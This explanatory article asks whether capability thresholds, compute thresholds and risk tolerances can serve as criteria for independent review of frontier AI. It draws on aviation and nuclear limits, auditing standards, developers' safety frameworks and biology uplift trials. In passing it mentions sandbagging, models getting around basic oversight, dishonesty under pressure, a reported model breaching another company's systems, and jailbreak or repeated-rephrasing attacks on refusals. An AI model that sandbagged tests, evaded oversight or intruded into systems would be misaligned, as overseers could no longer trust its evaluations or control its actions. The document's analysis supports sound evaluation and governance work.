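# Can capability thresholds, compute thresholds and risk tolerances serve as criteria for independent review of frontier AI?

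## What does an independent reviewer need a risk criterion for?

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models currently available, such as those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build. Governments and developers worry that these models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems, or could act on their own in ways that are hard to stop. Developers test their models for these dangers before deciding whether to release them. In an external review, a party outside the developer assesses the model or the developer's handling of it, with or without access to private information.

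An independent reviewer can learn a great deal about a model and still be unable to say whether it is safe enough. To judge that, the reviewer needs a risk criterion, which is a standard for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The *risk criteria* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar definition from an international vocabulary. Its examples include laws, standards and an organization's own objectives. A company that writes its own limit therefore has a risk criterion in the ordinary sense, but that does not settle whether an outsider can use it to reach an independent verdict.

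Suppose a food code requires restaurants to keep cold food at 5 °C or below, and a health inspector measures 9 °C in one kitchen. The limit is the criterion, the reading is the evidence, and the verdict is that the kitchen fails. Without the code, the inspector and the cook could disagree about whether 9 °C is too warm, and a better thermometer would not settle it. If the cook set the limit and could change it after the reading, the kitchen could pass every time, even if everyone reported the temperature honestly.

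Frontier AI has no equivalent of such a food code. Governments, developers and the public have not agreed how much risk from it is too much, though some older industries do have an agreed limit.

### Settled criteria: airliners and reactors

Under US regulations, a system failure that would normally destroy an airliner and kill many of the people aboard must be "extremely improbable". The regulation contains no figure, but in its advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration interprets the phrase as an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. People often shorten this to one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but the limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, not to the airplane as a whole.

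The number has a fairly rough origin. In the 1960s the British aviation authority, then certifying the supersonic airliner Concorde, put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the airplane's systems caused a tenth of such accidents. It later assumed that an airplane had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

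- 10⁻⁶ severe accidents per flight hour × 10% = 10⁻⁷ from systems
- 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 failure conditions = 10⁻⁹ for each condition

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the value, reasoning that airliners in service have remained acceptably safe. None of the three inputs was a precise measurement. The number is useful to a reviewer because a regulator set it and because it is in place before a manufacturer starts to analyze a new airplane.

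To show compliance, the manufacturer lists the ways each system can fail and classifies them by severity. A "major" failure condition may have a probability of up to about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and a "hazardous" one up to about 10⁻⁷. For catastrophic conditions, the manufacturer usually draws a fault tree, a diagram that traces the catastrophe back to every combination of component failures that could cause it. Engineers multiply the probabilities within each combination and add up the results. The FAA then decides whether the manufacturer has shown compliance.

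Meeting a numerical limit is not enough to satisfy the FAA. Its rules prohibit any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and it will not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the failure can happen. In one of the agency's worked examples, two failures have a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring together on a flight of two and a half hours. The combination still breaks the rules because one of the failures can go undetected for 1,000 hours and has a 4-in-1,000 chance of being present, above a separate limit of 1 in 1,000. The FAA also concedes that failure data are seldom precise, and treats a result within a factor of three as still "on the order of" the limit. It does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to flight crew errors.

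Nuclear regulators use core damage frequency, the probability per year of an accident that damages the fuel in a reactor's core. Finland's regulator, STUK, set a limit of 10⁻⁵ per year, or once in 100,000 years of operation, and a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year for a large release of radioactive material. *Main results and conclusions of the OL3 Level 1 and Level 2* (Kollasko, Dirksen and colleagues, 2018) reports a calculated core damage frequency of 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ and a large-release frequency of 7.7 × 10⁻⁸ for the reactor Olkiluoto 3, each about a sixth of its limit.

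The analysts' method resembles the one for airplanes. They listed the events that could start an accident during full operation and in eleven shutdown states, including pipe breaks, fires, earthquakes and the loss of outside power. They then modeled which safety systems would have to fail for each event to end in core damage. The new design had no operating record, so they used records from older German and French reactors. They also ran simulations to see how much the result could change given the uncertainty in the inputs.

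Kollasko and several of the co-authors worked for the companies that built the plant, and the rest worked for TVO, which operates it, so the evidence was not independent. But STUK set the limit and gave the verdict. World Nuclear News' *Regulator concludes Finnish EPR can operate safely* quotes STUK's project manager as stating that the plant and TVO meet the Finnish safety requirements. While the plant was under construction, STUK replaced the guide that contained the limits but kept both numbers.

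A policy paper from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, gives a core damage figure of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, ten times looser than Finland's, and calls it a "subsidiary goal". In 1996 an advisory committee wanted to make it a fundamental goal, and the agency's staff recommended postponing the decision. The US figure is a goal and Finland's is a design requirement, so the two are not quite comparable, but the gap illustrates that such numbers do not follow from physics. Some settled criteria are not probabilities at all. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), the newest US licensing rule includes a radiation dose limit of 25 rem for the accidents that a plant's design must withstand, and calls for "comprehensive risk metrics" to demonstrate safety in other events.

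### Five tests of a suitable criterion

Companies hire accountants to vouch for more than financial statements, including sustainability reports and compliance with laws, so accountants have had to work out what makes a criterion usable. Their rules are in a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). *ISAE 3000* defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner gathers evidence, compares the subject with criteria and writes a conclusion for "intended users", the people who will rely on it. For a frontier model, those users might be legislators, business customers or the public.

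The board requires the practitioner to check the criteria before accepting an engagement. It warns that without suitable criteria, any conclusion is open to individual interpretation. If the criteria are unsuitable and can't be corrected, the practitioner must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. Suitable criteria have five characteristics. The examples of failure below are hypothetical.

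| Test | What the IAASB requires | What failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The criterion yields information that helps intended users decide. | A limit on a model's score in a school chemistry exam tells a government nothing about whether the model helps people build weapons. |
| Completeness | The resulting information omits no factor that could reasonably be expected to affect users' decisions. | A criterion covers what the public can do with a model and ignores what a thief could do with a stolen copy. |
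| Reliability | Different practitioners, in similar circumstances, get reasonably consistent results. | Two competent reviewers read the same test results, and only one of them concludes that the model gives "significant" help. |
| Neutrality | The resulting information is free from bias. | A developer words the limit after seeing the results, so that its own model falls just below. |
| Understandability | Intended users can understand the resulting information. | Legislators read that a model "passed" and cannot tell how much danger a pass allows. |

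The board requires only reasonable consistency, so the aviation limit is reliable in the table's sense even though it tolerates a factor of three. The board also leaves the weighing of the five characteristics to professional judgment. But it rules out vague descriptions of expectations, which matters for any criterion that depends on a word like "significant" or "severe".

The standard provides for two levels of confidence. In reasonable assurance the reviewer states an opinion, while in limited assurance the reviewer states only whether anything has come up to suggest a material error. A criterion that is unsuitable for one level is unsuitable for the other, so a reviewer cannot make up for a poor criterion by offering limited assurance. But if suitable criteria exist for one aspect of the subject, the reviewer can report on that aspect alone, and may need to make clear that the report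 does not cover the rest.

The origin of a criterion also matters. Unless there are signs otherwise, the IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable if they are prescribed by law, or if they are relevant and come from recognized expert bodies that follow a transparent process. Criteria designed for a single review get no such presumption, and ideally the users or the party commissioning the review would acknowledge that they fit the purpose. A threshold in a statute therefore starts with an advantage over one in a company's own policy, but loses it if it turns out to measure the wrong thing.

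The board wrote all this for professional accountants, but nothing in the five tests depends on accounting. They offer a standard that neither AI developers nor their critics devised.

### Facts, procedures and acceptable risk

Much useful review needs no risk criterion. Suppose the restaurant keeps a logbook of refrigerator temperatures. The inspector can check the entries against a thermometer, and can check whether the staff took a reading twice a day, as the restaurant's own food safety plan requires. Neither check requires the 5 °C limit, which the inspector needs only to state that the food is safe to serve.

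For a frontier model the equivalents are these:

- **Whether stated facts are true.** Did the developer run the test that it describes, on the model that it released, and get the published score?
- **Whether the developer followed a procedure.** Did it carry out the tests, and obtain the approvals, that its policy requires before a release?
- **Whether the risk is acceptable.** Is the danger that remains, after all the precautions, small enough to go ahead?

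A reviewer checking whether a developer followed its written procedure can use that procedure as a criterion under the IAASB's definition, but it is not a risk criterion. A developer could follow every step of a weak policy and earn a clean report, which would be accurate but would not show how dangerous the model is. Accountants draw a related distinction for agreed-upon procedures engagements, in which the practitioner carries out steps the client has settled in advance and reports factual findings without drawing a conclusion from them.

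Proposals for auditing AI companies tend to combine these tasks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such auditing as verifying developers' safety and security claims and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards, which it lists as the company's own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Verifying claims can start without any agreement on acceptable risk. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluation requires "a meaningful set of safety and security standards". An auditor with only the company's policy to go by can judge little more than whether the company follows it.

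### Three provisional substitutes

In place of an agreed level of acceptable risk, developers and lawmakers use or propose three other kinds of criteria. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a meeting that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD convened at the AI Action Summit, notes that the terms for these have no universally accepted definitions.

A **capability threshold** is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says it should strengthen its safeguards or take other action. Safeguards are measures that lower risk, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or protecting its files from theft. Developers set out their capability thresholds in safety frameworks, which are their published policies on severe risks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety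 Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesizing a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. This threshold describes what a model can do, but not how likely somebody is to use that ability or how many people would die.

A **compute threshold** is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on a computer. Lawmakers use computation because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and because it is comparatively easy to measure. But it is only a rough guide to risk, since better algorithms can make a small model dangerous and a large model may have only harmless abilities.

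A **risk tolerance** is a stated maximum for the probability and size of harm. Organizations can also express such a limit in words, but here the term means a numerical one, such as the highest acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills a given number of people. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a risk threshold. Of the three criteria, it most resembles the aviation and nuclear limits, but whether such numbers can carry over to AI is disputed.

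All three criteria are provisional, and their supporters largely present them that way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, considers compute thresholds at best an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look. It considers risk thresholds too hard to implement now because there is too little historical data and no reliable way to estimate the risk, but it expects them to offer a more direct basis for decisions if such methods are developed. Until then, it treats capability thresholds as a compromise. This is convenient for the forum's members, who write the thresholds themselves, though that does not make the technical reasons wrong.

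Better measurement would solve only part of the problem. Participants in the summit meeting said that setting a threshold means deciding how safe is safe enough, and so involves many value judgments, which a precise-looking probability can hide. They wanted governments, civil society and the public to help set thresholds. Developers still choose the wording of capability thresholds, the most common type in safety frameworks so far.

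## What do developers' capability thresholds say?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the safety frameworks of twelve developers and lists capability thresholds first among their shared components. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models. Under these frameworks, a developer starts with a threat model, a specific account of who or what could cause harm with a model and by which steps. It derives a threshold from the threat model and runs evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. It then makes a determination, a formal decision on whether the model has crossed the threshold, and applies the matching safeguards.

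### From threat model to safeguard

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes this chain in some detail. Its main thresholds are "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. One of them covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A biological weapon is a good example of how the links connect.

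The company first looks for the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm. xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, has published one such path, in which an attacker plans the attack, finds a design such as a DNA sequence, builds the pathogen with laboratory protocols and equipment, tests it, and then revises the design. A model could help at any of these steps.

Google DeepMind then defines the threshold as the minimal set of capabilities that a model needs for such a path to work. To reach the threshold for weapons, a model must give people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale". Uplift here means how much better people do at a task with the model than with no generative AI at all.

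Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" to find out how close a model is to the threshold. A biological evaluation might resemble BioLP-bench, a test xAI has used, in which the model must find the one mistake inserted into a laboratory protocol. Google DeepMind tries to give the model the tools and extra computation that real users would probably supply. Evaluators call this effort to bring out a model's full ability "elicitation". The company also sets an "alert threshold", based on test results, expert opinion or other information. The model should reach this threshold early enough that it does not pass the critical level between two full assessments.

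After an alert, the company examines whether the model has reached the critical level, with outside experts "as needed". It may conclude that the model is still far from that level and move the alert threshold. If the model has reached the level, the company recommends protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Before a public release, the company also develops safeguards such as refusal training, monitoring and user verification, and writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body decides whether to accept the safety case.

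So Google DeepMind makes two judgments, one about the model's ability and one about the risk that remains after safeguards. When judging the remaining risk, it may consider marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what other developers' models already pose. The company reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if a competitor has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards. The same model could therefore be acceptable or unacceptable depending on what competitors have recently released. The company concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

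If an outside reviewer accepts a company's threat model, the review will leave out any risks that the threat model omits. Google DeepMind's weapons threshold concerns people with low to medium resources, so a model that helped only a well-funded laboratory to invent a new weapon would not cross it. Anthropic has a separate threshold for that case.

### The wordings side by side

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and others for misaligned systems and automated research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical level for each area the company tracks, including cybersecurity. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 17, 2026, has five critical levels and introduced two "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe risks. The table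 paraphrases the abilities and quotes the words a reviewer would have to interpret.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Words that need judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them | "significantly help"; "serious potential" for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Take the place of rare experts, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy a new weapon without recruiting one | "functionally substitute"; "scarce human expertise"; "primary barrier" |
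| OpenAI, High (cybersecurity) | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, by automating whole operations or by automating the search for flaws and their exploitation | "reasonably hardened targets"; "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
| OpenAI, Critical (cybersecurity) | Find unknown flaws of every severity and build working attacks on them with no human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | "many hardened real-world critical systems"; "novel strategies" |
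| Google DeepMind, critical: weapons | Give less-resourced people uplift that adds expected harm | "low to medium resourced"; "severe scale" |
| Google DeepMind, tracked: weapons | Give the same people uplift that makes smaller attacks a real prospect | "material risk"; "significant but not severe harm" |
| Google DeepMind, critical: cyber | Give uplift with damaging cyberattacks | "sufficient uplift"; "high impact" |
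| Google DeepMind, critical: manipulation (exploratory) | Change people's beliefs and behavior over a series of interactions | "systematically and substantially"; "high stakes contexts" |
| Google DeepMind, critical: research acceleration | Speed up AI progress beyond its historical rate | "substantially accelerating" |
| Google DeepMind, critical: research automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a similar cost | "fully automate"; "approximately comparable" |
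| Google DeepMind, tracked: stealth and situational awareness | Understand its own circumstances and get around basic oversight | "cannot rule out"; "significantly undermining human control" |

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the framework would change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was already under way. But OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra, a model it had not yet released, met the Critical level for cybersecurity.

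The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at its High level. At the Critical level it also needs them during development, and the framework calls for a halt to development until OpenAI has specified what adequate safeguards would be. For the non-novel weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain protections that include filters on dangerous conversations and controls against theft. It also recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

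### How two reviewers could read the same words

Suppose a trial gives 200 biology graduates a series of laboratory tasks, and half of them have access to a model. Thirty of the 100 with the model finish the tasks, compared with 20 of the 100 without it. One reviewer concludes that the model helps significantly because it raised the success rate by half. Another points out that 70 people with the model still failed, and that finishing the tasks is far from making and using a weapon. Both views are consistent with the data and with Anthropic's sentence.

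Reviewers could also disagree about how severe the harm has to be. Suppose the most likely weapon is a chemical one that would kill 200 people. California's law on frontier AI, as xAI quotes it, counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, gives existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples, and says it isn't adopting a statutory definition. The chemical attack would therefore count as catastrophic under California's definition, but probably not for a reviewer working from Anthropic's examples.

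Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is more tightly worded because its footnotes define several terms. A well-resourced team is, for example, one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs. The "small number" of world-leading specialists means something like hundreds, and the harm must be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. But "functionally substitute" is still open to interpretation. If a model answers design questions as well as a leading specialist, one reviewer may consider the specialist replaced. Another may think the specialist's main value is noticing when an experiment starts to go wrong, an ability that a written exam would not test. The wording also rests on the factual premise that expertise is the main barrier to new weapons. A reviewer who believed that production or dissemination was harder would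 want much more evidence that a team could get all the way to an attack.

OpenAI's phrase "many hardened" systems is hard to apply partly because reviewers could disagree about which systems to count. Suppose a model breaks into 12 of 40 systems in a test. Twelve may be many, but a skeptical reviewer could object that five of them lacked recent security updates and so were not hardened, and that only three were critical in the sense that hospitals or power grids depend on them. The phrase "of all severity levels" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the model must find the worst flaws in every system or in at least one of them.

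OpenAI's restatements of the test vary. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), from August 7, repeats the threshold almost word for word, including the condition that the model work without human intervention. By September 1, OpenAI was describing a model that can attack "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was probably simplifying for a general audience, but a model that needs a hint from an engineer twice a day would meet the simpler version and arguably fail the original.

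Google DeepMind's phrase "additional expected harm" sounds more quantitative. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would cause, so a reviewer needs some estimate of how many people would attempt an attack and how many would succeed. If any increase counts, a model that raises a tiny probability by a tiny amount crosses the threshold. Otherwise, the reviewer needs to know how large an increase must be to count, and the capability threshold is then a risk tolerance without a stated number.

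Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and that different parties may hold very different views of what a good risk assessment is. Its preferred remedy is for third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI for a similar gap, because its framework hardly discusses the evaluations themselves. Readers have to look for those in the reports that OpenAI publishes with its models.

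### xAI's numerical limits

For a while xAI did use numerical thresholds. Its December 2025 framework set two conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted queries in an internal set of biology and chemistry questions, which xAI had developed with the biosecurity organization SecureBio. It also had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers when asked neutrally with its answers under pressure to lie.

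xAI has since dropped both limits. Its current framework, in effect since June 30, 2026, contains no figure for either and does not mention MASK (xAI, 2026). The company now weighs benchmark results together with other evidence, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment".

The numbers did make xAI easier to hold to account. When it released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, xAI wrote that the MASK results raised no serious concerns because few people would use the model as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post about the August 2025 framework, pointed out that the limit applied to every deployment, whatever the model was for. The critic could see this from the company's own wording, without expertise in catastrophic risk. The post also noted that xAI had not disclosed whether the model met the 1-in-20 limit. Outsiders could not run that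 test because its query set was internal.

But a model could meet both limits and still be dangerous. The first limit tests a safeguard more than a capability, because a model able to explain how to make a pathogen passes if it usually refuses to do so. Someone who steals the weights may be able to remove that safeguard. A model could also stay under an average of 1 in 20 across many queries while answering every question about one crucial step.

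Repeated attempts can also raise the chance that a model answers a dangerous question. If each rephrasing had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, the chance of at least one answer in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes 50% at 14 attempts and reaches about 95% at 60. Real attempts are not independent, and a well-trained model may refuse a given question every time. The limit alone cannot distinguish such a model from one that answers after an hour of repeated attempts.

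xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) illustrates how much depends on the choice of test. In ordinary chat, the model complied with almost none of the harmful requests, and with only 1 or 2% when users tried to trick it with jailbreaks. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks as an agent, the violation rate was 30%. None of these is necessarily the test behind the 1-in-20 limit. But a reviewer who had only the chat results would come away with a much better impression of the model than one who had both.

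The MASK limit is harder to defend. A model that lies on 49 items out of 100 passes, and it is not obvious why the limit should be half rather than a tenth. In the Substack version of the post, the critic argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, meaning a disaster caused by a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. That may be slightly too strong, because a model that readily deceives people is probably harder to control, which is roughly why xAI chose the test. But lying under pressure in a benchmark is very different from sabotaging a company's safety research, and a model might do either without the other.

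### Relevance against reliability

The accountants' five tests give almost opposite results for the two kinds of threshold.

| Test | Described abilities, such as "significantly help" | xAI's former numerical limits |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Good. Help with weapons is what a government wants to know about. | Poor. Refusals and honesty scores are distant stand-ins for catastrophe. |
| Completeness | Mixed. The words cover many routes to a weapon, but not the chance that somebody will try. | Poor. The limits leave out theft and harmful work by agents. |
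| Reliability | Poor. Competent reviewers can reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence. | Good, if reviewers use the same questions, settings and scoring. |
| Neutrality | Weak. The developer can settle on a meaning after it sees the results. | Mixed. A fixed number is hard to bend afterward, but the developer chose the test and the limit. |
| Understandability | Mixed. The sentence is clear, but how much danger it allows is not. | Mixed. Anyone can read "1 in 20", and many would mistake it for a probability of harm. |

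Choosing what to measure for a capability threshold involves a trade-off between relevance and reliability. The most worrying abilities are hard to measure, because nobody can ethically watch real attackers try to build a weapon with a model's help. Refusal rates are easier to measure but are much weaker evidence of danger. Aviation regulators can use a single number that is both relevant and reliable, because engineers can calculate how component failures combine to cause a crash. Nobody can similarly convert a benchmark score into a number of deaths.

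Limiting thresholds to risks that developers can measure makes the thresholds less complete. OpenAI sets High and Critical levels only for risks that meet five conditions, one of which is that the company can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential harm. Several risks did not meet all five, including nuclear and radiological weapons and "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in tests than it can. OpenAI studies these risks but does not set High and Critical levels for them.

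More precise definitions can reduce this trade-off. Anthropic's footnotes make its novel-weapons threshold more reliable without changing its subject, because they define the team, the specialists and the baseline. A similar footnote to "significantly help" could state how large an increase in success counts, and over which steps of the process. OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement includes a number that is close to the actual concern. A model reaches this level if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. A reviewer would still have to decide what counts as a generation, but would have much less room for interpretation than with "substantially accelerating".

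Google DeepMind's alert thresholds point to another compromise, in which a test score triggers a closer look and people then judge whether the model has the ability described. A reviewer could reliably check whether a model triggered the alert if the company set the score in advance and disclosed it. The alert would protect the public only if models that score below the threshold lack the dangerous ability.

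## What can test results prove about a threshold?

A low score shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability only if a model with that ability would have scored higher. Evaluators have few ways to check this. The maker of a smoke detector can test it with a fire, but nobody has a model known to have helped someone build a pandemic weapon, so nobody can confirm that a biology test would detect such a model.

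Judging from a test score whether a model has crossed a threshold takes several steps. Suppose a model correctly answers 40% of a set of questions about laboratory mistakes. The evaluators must infer how well it finds such mistakes in general, then how much that would help a person working in a laboratory, and finally whether that much help is "significant". Test results inform the first two steps, but the third depends mostly on how the threshold is worded.

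The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common ways to infer from test results whether a model has crossed a threshold. In a relative assessment, the developer compares the new model with an older one it considers safe. If the new model scores lower throughout, it is presumably safe too, unless the developer was wrong about the old one. In a bottleneck assessment, the developer picks a skill that attackers would need and tests whether the model can supply it. The forum warns that a model could fail such a test and still help attackers in ways that nobody tested. In a threat simulation, one group of people uses the model to carry out a harmless version of an attack's main steps, and another group attempts the same steps without it. A simulation needs the fewest assumptions, but it can take months.

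### Ruling an ability in or out

A single genuine success can show that a model has an ability. If a model breaks into a fully updated test server, the evaluators know that it can do so at least sometimes. A failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the instructions, tools and time it was given.

More attempts help, but less than one might expect. Suppose a model makes 20 independent attempts at a task and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The highest rate that the evaluators cannot exclude at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

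- (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05
- *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A model that fails 20 times out of 20 could still have a true success rate of about 14%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. To bring that limit down to 1%, evaluators need 299 attempts without a success, the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05. When every attempt fails, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

Whether a 1% chance of success per attempt is low enough depends on how much the attacker loses by failing. An attacker who loses little can keep trying, as under xAI's former refusal limit, and a hacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The same 1% is far more reassuring if each attempt takes months in a laboratory.

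Even 299 failures support a conclusion only about the tested task, attempted in the tested way. A model that cannot find a flaw in one program may find one in another. How testers draw out a model's abilities can matter just as much. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing, includes results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, on a task that required making code run faster. Anthropic counted a 200-fold speedup as equal to eight hours of human work. Opus 4.6 achieved 190-fold with the standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organizes its work, and 427-fold with an experimental one. A reviewer who saw only the first figure would have placed the model just below the eight-hour mark. Running the standard scaffold 300 more times would have made that figure more precise, but it would not have shown what the model could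 do with the other scaffold.

The attempts also have to be independent of one another. A broken tool can make a model fail every time, and the calculation would then count one fault as hundreds of pieces of evidence. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that it had overlooked some tool errors when it tested Claude Opus 4.8. The errors had changed the scores only slightly, but the company did not know this until it found them.

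The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching the elicitation effort to what realistic attackers could manage, including by testing versions of a model that rarely refuse. It also advises developers to leave a margin for better techniques or to treat results as valid for a limited time. Users often find better ways to work with a model in the months after its release, so a test result can go out of date even if the model stays the same.

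### A randomized trial in a real laboratory

Benchmarks measure what a model can answer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of what people can do with the answers, the largest public trial of its kind up to that point. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet without AI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

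The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks were to practice measuring small volumes of liquid, keep human cells growing, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure an amount of RNA. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and let them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main outcome, registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production.

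| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Cell culture, people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| A "typical" task, estimated from all five | n/a | n/a | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

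Each P value is the chance of a gap at least this large in the models' favor if the models made no difference. Both upper limits are 2.62 by coincidence. The estimate for a typical task deserves less weight than the main outcome, because the researchers decided on that analysis after the trial.

The models did not raise the success rate on the main outcome by a statistically significant amount, but this does not show that they made no difference. The interval for the ratio of success rates with and without models runs from about 0.25 to 2.6. At the top of that range, models would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, which many reviewers would call significant help. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but so few people succeeded that the trial lost much of its statistical power. They estimate that it had about a 36% chance of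 detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The models also seemed to help with parts of the work. The group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier. Cloning, the DNA assembly task, went less well, partly because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a very different result for computer-based tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two studies' ratios measure different things and are not directly comparable, but a reviewer who had only this study could easily overestimate how much the models would help in a laboratory.

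People may also fail to use a model's full capabilities. In Zhang's study, models working alone often outperformed the novices who used them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image for analysis, though Hong and colleagues did not find that those who uploaded more images did better at cell culture. A trial with inexperienced users measures the model and its users together, so it may underestimate what a more skillful attacker could do.

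### What the null result means for later models

The trial cannot show that a later model falls below a threshold. It mostly tested models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and by the end of 2026 developers had released several newer generations. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, because the models and people's skill with them will change.

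The gap between benchmarks and laboratory work may also change from one model to the next, so it would be a mistake to discount benchmark results by a fixed amount. If wrong DNA sequences were holding the novices back, a model that gets the sequences right could close much of the gap at once. But the trial left out some real obstacles, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it could overstate how far a novice would get.

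The baseline does carry over to later trials. Experts used to disagree about how well novices would do without AI, and the trial has now measured this for one set of tasks. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors argues that this would make it easier to interpret a later trial that found a difference of, say, 15 percentage points.

Repeating the trial for every model isn't practical. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Companies released four new frontier models during the trial. The METR post proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that developers run on each model. The proposal depends on developers being able to tighten safeguards after a release, which they cannot do once they have published a model's weights.

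The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. This calls for some caution because the forum's members build the models. But Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers finalized their analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group.

### A developer's own trial

Developers run smaller trials that fit their release schedules better. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

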